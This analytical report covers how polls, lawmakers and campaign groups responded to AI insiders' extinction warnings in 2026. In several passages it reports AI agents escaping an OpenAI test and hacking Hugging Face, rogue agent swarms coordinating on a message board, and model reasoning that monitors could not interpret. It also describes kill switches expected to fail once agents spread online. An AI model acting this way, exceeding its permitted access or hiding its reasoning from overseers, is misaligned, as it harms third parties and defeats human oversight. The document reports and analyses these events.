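Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults by phone in mid-March, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). At the end of September, the figure was 53%. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, and Quinnipiac describes the result as little changed.

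In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the rise could be chance. It could also be part of a slow increase that was happening anyway.

Polls show no sign that the share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast jumped after the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and YouGov found 63% in July. AP-NORC found 64% after the warnings. These polls had different answer options, and 16% of Pew's respondents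 said they weren't sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too fast" in Pew's poll and about 65% did in AP-NORC's. This difference probably isn't a real fall, because unsure people who have to pick an answer may pick "about right".

The repeated questions are good evidence against a large change in everyday attitudes to AI, but weak evidence about views on extinction, because none of them is about it. A person could raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 10% after reading Hubinger and still find AI useful at work. In the ABC/Post poll, 57% called AI bad for society while 50% called it good for them personally, which suggests that some people judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on them.

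In Opinium's British poll, by contrast, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, as did about a third of those aged 18 to 34. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Opinium's Priya Minhas took this as a sign that the warnings were changing behaviour as well as attitudes. She may be right, but people are bad at knowing why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings gives them a respectable reason to cite. Usage records from before and after 8 September would be better evidence.

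### The longer trend

Opinion of AI had been getting worse for at least a year before Coxon's thread. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten respondents said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor reported that this reversed two years of improving attitudes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

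Long-running poll series are rare, as Our World in Data points out, because most pollsters ask a question only once. The best series on extinction is from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. A second YouGov (2023) poll that November put the share at 43%. It fell to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but was back at 43% in YouGov's June 2025 poll.

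The first of these readings came days after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. Concern then fell ten points in 20 months, even as the technology kept improving. This suggests that some of the worry in 2023 depended on the coverage. There is no reading from before the letter, so it is unclear how much the letter raised concern.

The latest figures are from September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The gap between the two groups has grown from 3 points to 17.

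The warnings can't fully explain why Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats were concerned compared with 37% of Republicans. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and called warnings about it a "hoax", so some Republicans may be following him. Others may have liked his policy because they already weren't worried. The gap also varies with the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed mainly in how many chose "significant risk", with 26% on the left and 17% on the right. By October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC/Post poll.

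Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In YouGov's 2023 poll on causes of extinction, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Young people use AI more and may worry more for other reasons, so these results don't show that using AI makes people more concerned.

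### An evening at Harvard

Experiments and before-and-after studies can, in principle, isolate the effect of a warning better than polls, which can't separate it from the effects of everything else that happens in the same month.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after.

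The 89 respondents' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract leads with the median's rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose between seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to the next range up. Most respondents (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

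| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People new to the arguments changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, since people who already knew them had less to learn. The bottom row covers only two people, so little can be concluded from it. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% before the event to 28% afterwards.

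The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. One of the study's authors was also the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. Kestin and Soares are open about most of the study's weaknesses.

The audience, which had come to an evening lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was also unusual, even for Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. A more sceptical audience might have shifted more, because more people in it could have been persuaded, or it might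 not have shifted at all.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

A much larger study has the comparison group that the Harvard one lacked. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They assigned people to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

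Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but participants read only five headlines.

The experiments mainly tested whether headlines about existential risk reduce concern about harms AI already causes, as critics like Lennard suspect. The first pointed slightly toward more concern about immediate harms. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the study's many comparisons. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop. If the headlines distract people from immediate harms at all, the effect is too small or unstable to show up reliably in samples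 of several thousand.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, as in the polls. The study is weaker evidence of how much a warning changes people's estimates of extinction risk. Its clearest result is for "capability", and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that people answering that question confused how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be. They also collected the answers in the same sitting, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

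Their result covers what individuals worry about, but not what editors print, what foundations fund or what regulators spend their time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, leaves those questions open, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Even if voters can worry about more than one risk at once, ministers have limited time to deal with them.

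### Who gives the warning

Neither study varied the messenger, so neither can show whether an insider persuades people better than a professor or a company does. Researchers could test this with a simple trial. They would give everyone the same warning, but tell one group that it came from a researcher who had quit Anthropic, another that it came from a university scientist and a third that it came from an AI company. They would then ask people to estimate the probability of extinction and say whether they support a specific law. To have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in support between two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each.

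The polls give reason to expect that a warning's effect depends on who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust could make people dismiss Amodei's warnings as advertising, but it could also make them believe Coxon, who was accusing those leaders of recklessness. Without a trial, we can't tell whether insiders are especially persuasive, as is commonly assumed.

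### One hundred million views

Lichtenberg's view counts are the nearest thing to a natural comparison between warnings:

| Resignation post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, although the two had a similar theme. Sharma's figure covers only two days, and his letter hardly discussed AI extinction. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past the post. Lichtenberg at one point describes the 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which a count of views can't establish.

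One explanation for the difference is an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, and some of the people who find it plausible then repeat it.

Lichtenberg also mentions information cascades, in which people copy each other for sensible reasons. Suppose each person has private evidence about whether AI is dangerous that is right 60% of the time. The first two people announce that it is dangerous. The third has evidence that it isn't, but reasons that two people probably know better than one, and agrees with them. Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand people may end up endorsing the claim, but their endorsements reflect only the evidence of the first two, who will both be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

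Lichtenberg's other explanation is that the audience had already turned against the industry. Several trackers found that opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 77% of Americans were worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, whereas hardly anyone was polling on the subject when Leike resigned in 2024.

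This account fits the dates, but one survey result doesn't fit it well. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points to 61% between early spring and summer, while broader views of AI stayed stable. People can evidently object to a local data centre without changing their minds about AI. Anger about data centres may still have made them more willing to pass on bad news about AI companies.

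The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily in an audience that is already hostile. There were other differences too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Hubinger backed Coxon with a number almost at once. There are only three posts to compare and at least four differences between them, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

If repetition produced much of the public's concern, that concern should fade as coverage does, as it apparently did after the spring of 2023. If people have turned against AI because of their bills and jobs, their concern should last as long as those problems do. ABC and The Washington Post could help determine which explanation is right by asking their extinction question again in a month without a publicized resignation.

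## How lawmakers used the warnings

American lawmakers had been quoting AI builders' fears for three years before Coxon resigned. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a line from 2015 in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Altman also asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

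Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His most urgent warning was that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced models, but Congress never created one.

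In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. He and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, both asked for legal protection for whistleblowers. Senators, who had earlier cited the company heads as evidence that even the industry wanted a regulator, cited the former staff as evidence that companies couldn't be left to police themselves.

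California came closest to turning such warnings into law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that they had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly, and that OpenAI's opposition to the bill disappointed but didn't surprise them. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Their letter gave biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure as examples of severe risks and didn't mention extinction.

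The letters against SB 1047 came mainly from companies, start-up founders and academics. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Some prominent lab researchers, including Yann LeCun, also opposed it, but employees don't seem to have written a letter against it on the same scale. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people would use them.

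### Whistleblower clauses

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Companies can't use contracts to forbid such reports, and the largest must offer an anonymous internal channel. These protections address two complaints in the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts and that exit agreements silenced staff.

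Wiener, however, had included whistleblower protection in SB 1047 in February 2024, months before that letter or the Senate testimony, so neither can have been the source of the clause. The OpenAI dispute and the testimony probably made the protection easier to defend. When Wiener tried again in 2025, the first version of SB 53 contained little besides whistleblower protection. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 in many other ways, has no comparable clause.

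The link between the warnings and legislation is stronger in Congress. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its employee agreements the year before, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Hawley and others. Saunders and Toner had asked a Senate subcommittee for such a law, and several of the bill's sponsors sat on the full committee. The bill had not passed by the summer of 2026. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the only AI bill the current Congress had enacted by then was a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes.

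SB 53 would have given Coxon little protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and he had spent almost his whole career training models. It also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to the public, as he did on X. He says he revealed no secrets, so he may not have needed protection.

### The first 48 hours

Coxon posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and lawmakers were responding by the next day. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He recalled Elon Musk once telling him the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* also quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who called the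 thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act. Lori Trahan, another House Democrat, said safety researchers were resigning and models were breaking out of labs while companies raced ahead. Bernie Sanders cited a poll in favour of banning superintelligence.

All four were already working on AI legislation, and the thread gave them a new argument for it. Others called for new action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of the House to build "firewalls" against the dangers of a race to superintelligence. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, replied to Coxon that the problem could "easily be solved" by regulation that let research continue safely, Mint reported. That was optimistic, because Coxon had described a race between companies, and to some extent between countries, that he didn't think any single company could end.

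The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* described the reaction as broader than after earlier warnings by lab staff, because it included politicians who seldom argued about AI. Most of these politicians were Democrats. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against rushing.

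The British government responded more cautiously. When CBS News asked the country's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims for *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson neither endorsed nor disputed them. The spokesperson said the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before. But Anthropic had just disclosed that it hadn't shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, so the institute evidently couldn't count on access to every model.

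### How Hubinger's figure changed

Evan Hubinger's estimate was the only number in the first exchange, so politicians repeated it most. He had given it as his own view and considered current models a low risk. Within a day or so, retellings gave a different number and attributed it to a different source.

| Source | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 9 September | He personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% | |
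| Representative Ro Khanna, 10 September | Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher" resigned and gave a 10% chance of extinction | Merges Hubinger with Coxon and drops the time limit and "more than" |
| Senator Josh Hawley, in a letter to Altman that week | "Three Anthropic researchers" gave a chance above 10% within the next decade | Credits one person's number to three |

Khanna (2026) made the warning look stronger than it was by combining Hubinger's seniority and number with Coxon's resignation into one person. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. Coxon had resigned, but he was not its lead safety researcher and had given no number. A reader would reasonably give more weight to a safety chief who quits over a 10% risk of extinction than to either Hubinger or Coxon. Khanna then demanded a federal AI agency, certification before release, mandatory insurance, criminal penalties for releasing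 uncertified models, and oversight hearings with whistleblower protection. None of these measures depends on who gave the 10% figure, so the mistake weakens his evidence more than his proposals.

Hawley made a subtler error by attributing the estimate to "three Anthropic researchers" in a letter. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported the letter, and Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes the passage. He probably meant Hubinger, Coxon and Samuel Marks, who all warned of extinction that week, but only Hubinger is known to have given a probability. Attributing the estimate to all three would make it look corroborated. Hawley's letter was also about a hack by current models, while Hubinger was worried about future ones.

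News reports also changed Coxon's words. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He had written "by the end of the decade", which is only about four years away. This change weakens the original warning, as does Khanna's "10%" in place of Hubinger's "more than 10%", so the errors look more like haste than a deliberate effort to frighten people.

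### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Sanders was planning a ban before Coxon resigned. He and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, five days before the resignation, that they would introduce it. That April, Sanders had held a panel of American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol, where he cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate were not overstated.

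The day after Coxon's thread, news broke that Sanders would hold a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was on the programme, whereas the Senate's first closed AI forum, in September 2023, had included Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Leaving the companies out kept them from steering the discussion, but it also meant that senators heard from two people known for their alarm and nobody known to be sceptical, though Cotra could report what she had found in her investigation.

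Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

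Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than usual. The term usually means AI that beats the best humans at nearly everything, but their definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly decide that this covers models on sale in 2026, in which case the new department would have to supervise their destruction. If Sanders and Casar want to ban only future systems, they need a higher threshold.

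Some insiders' fears about AI also led them to support a particular law. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current lab employees supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path and said a ban would be a positive change. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who had earlier said it was "anybody's guess" how AI would turn out, thought that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders could therefore accurately say that some people building AI wanted his ban. Coxon was not among the supporters quoted.

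### Kokotajlo and the Senate hearing

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that lawmakers needed reliable information about what people had "actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that about 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board.

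In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He described people becoming like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He feared that if agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved in a year or two, nobody would notice until it was too late. His spoken statement didn't mention extinction or repeat his 70% estimate of catastrophe, so a senator could take the problem seriously without accepting that figure.

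Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already found reasoning in one OpenAI model that wasn't entirely in English and people couldn't fully understand (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This matters because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving.

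The senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. This disagreement has little to do with the size of the extinction risk. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate could still oppose an American pause if they thought China would then build the same systems, perhaps less carefully.

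Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their agents caused, and gave a crashed emergency room and a closed bank as examples. His letter to Altman had used the threat of human extinction to justify the investigation. Liability is poorly suited to that threat because nobody would be left to sue, but it could help indirectly if paying for smaller failures made companies more careful. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

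### New York asks for a number

Five days later Coxon testified in New York, where the City Council was considering its own AI bills. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

Coxon repeated his warning, telling the council that a loss of control was more likely than not. Menin asked the company witnesses to quantify the risk in the worst case. Dugan reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Ya Libnan (2026), in a repost of CNBC's story, reports that Menin concluded that none of the four companies present could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, and called their answers "troubling at best".

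Declining to give a number isn't evidence that the risk is high, because nobody can reliably measure it and a figure given under oath would probably have made the next day's headlines. But Dwyer's answer raised a question that the reports don't show her answering. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and OpenAI can't say that the chance is below 1%, on what grounds does it continue?

The journalists Sanger and Volz made a similar point by recalling Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the vice-president held that the government must act on even a remote risk that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. On that reasoning, lawmakers can act without deciding whether Hubinger's 10% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. However, the doctrine doesn't determine which action they should take, because it could justify either a pause or, for someone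 who sees a 1% chance that China would use superintelligence to dominate the world, racing ahead.

### What witnesses wanted and what the bills would do

Coxon told NBC on 13 September that the labs should regulate themselves while Congress worked out a longer-term framework. Hardly any lawmaker who cited his warning agreed. Menin said that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason". Senator Adam Schiff said on 8 October that voluntary commitments were not enough, because companies that put safety first risked falling behind (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). The White House came closest to Coxon's interim advice. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments there that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

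Coxon also expected kill switches to stop working once AI agents could spread across the internet. He said this four days after Lieu cited his thread as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. The New York council was considering a city-run switch when he testified. A switch that works for only a few years may still be worth having, but politicians who use his warning to promote one should mention that he expects it to stop working.

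Kokotajlo's requests fared better. He wanted much more openness about incidents, noting that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several rogue swarms and had given it six days on site. He also wanted companies to use far less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested 10% as an example.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined in November, would require incident reports and come close to meeting his second request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let a federal body limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to its development. Computing power is one of the main inputs. The body could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated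 AI research.

Hobbhahn had asked for evaluators to work inside the companies while models are still in development, and the SAFE AI Act would place government staff there. Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent organisations to check the companies' work. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and later opposed. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

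The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that developers should be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for serious harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He also warned that criminal laws on hacking often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. The bill Hawley announced the day before the hearing would make companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). That rule is weaker than Ohm's proposal and Hawley's own principle at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it". The SAFE AI Act seems closer to Ohm's proposal because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

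The biggest mismatch is in timing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the government could halt dangerous models almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would begin in July 2028. Coxon thinks things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by a date only a few months after the rules would begin.

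### The result by December 2026

None of the main federal proposals had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | First made public | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | 2023, under revision in 2026 | Companies responsible for reducing their models' harms |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft on 4 June, introduced 23 July, later revised | Plans for managing severe risks, incident reports and outside reviews |
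| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Developers must be able to shut their systems down |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | 29 August | Government tracks how far AI is automating AI research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
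| Hawley's liability bill | Announced 29 September | Liability for reckless design or use |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline on 19 November | Government testing inside companies, limits on pace |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December | Approval before release |

The first five proposals were public before Coxon resigned. The sixth came out the day after, too soon for him to have had much influence on it, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. His warning could have prompted only the last three, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December.

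The FRONTIER Act's safety rules began in a 269-page draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack became public. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By December, none of the three leading proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would override stronger state laws. But Trahan had lost Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer.

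All of the bills also had little time to pass. After Coxon's thread, the House was in session for only one week before it broke for the midterm elections. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of a Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

On 9 September, soon after the resignation, Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI. Coxon can't have influenced the vote, because California's legislature had finished its session at the end of August. The warnings may have influenced the executive order Newsom signed the following week to speed up the law's implementation.

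### How much the warnings caused

The summer's incidents probably did more than the warnings to produce these bills. Ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders in September to fast-track AI legislation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Casar had also signed a letter demanding hearings and federal guardrails because of the Hugging Face attack. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs justifies the SAFE AI Act by saying that companies write their own rules while their models break out and hack others. Beyer cites both "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

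In 2023 and 2024, Congress heard warnings from company heads and former staff, but there had been no major incident to illustrate them. Sanger and Volz write that past efforts led to hearings and statements of concern "but little else". In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, members introduced two major bills within days. One had been in preparation since June, so the attack may have hastened it without causing it.

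The resignation had a clearer effect on lawmakers' attention. Sanger and Volz report that until that week many lawmakers had thought about AI only in connection with voters' anger over data centres. The resignation also gave Hawley another justification for his investigation and gave the New York council its best-known witness. Five days after the thread, Schiff wrote that experts and executives were delivering a clear message and that "we must heed their call". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later, but he also says he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, so the September warnings may have affected when he acted more than what he believed.

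Lab employees have probably had their greatest influence on the contents of some of the bills. Representative George Whitesides said that his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the July letter in which lab employees asked for tools to pace AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The bill is one of the mildest, since his Republican co-sponsor's office says federal testing would remain voluntary for companies. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities grow may have the same origin, because a hack would more naturally lead lawmakers to think of security rules, liability and kill switches. The idea of limiting the pace of AI research came largely from people inside the AI companies, more than 1,300 of whom had signed the July letter before Coxon resigned.

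## Campaign groups, companies and their opponents

Lawmakers could quote Coxon within a day partly because campaign groups already existed to spread warnings like his. These groups look for insiders willing to talk, put them in touch with journalists and politicians, and pay people with large online audiences to explain the danger. Palisade Research, for example, filmed interviews with 12 current and former lab employees. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and launched Palisade, came to think there was plenty of research on AI evading human control but too few people explaining it, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026 in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

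### Who the groups are

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 with early support from Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Its 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. By April 2026 the institute had also funded 30 media projects, including online videos, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

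ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants countries to coordinate so that nobody creates superintelligence "anywhere". Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million. It also works on legislation. In *The Eight-Year Influence Operation*, sayerji (2026), a newsletter writer hostile to the group, quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", which is the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence. Sayerji first claimed that ControlAI had drafted both bills, then corrected the error. Campaign groups often help to write bills, but sayerji also says that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned ControlAI, and voters could reasonably want to know about its involvement.

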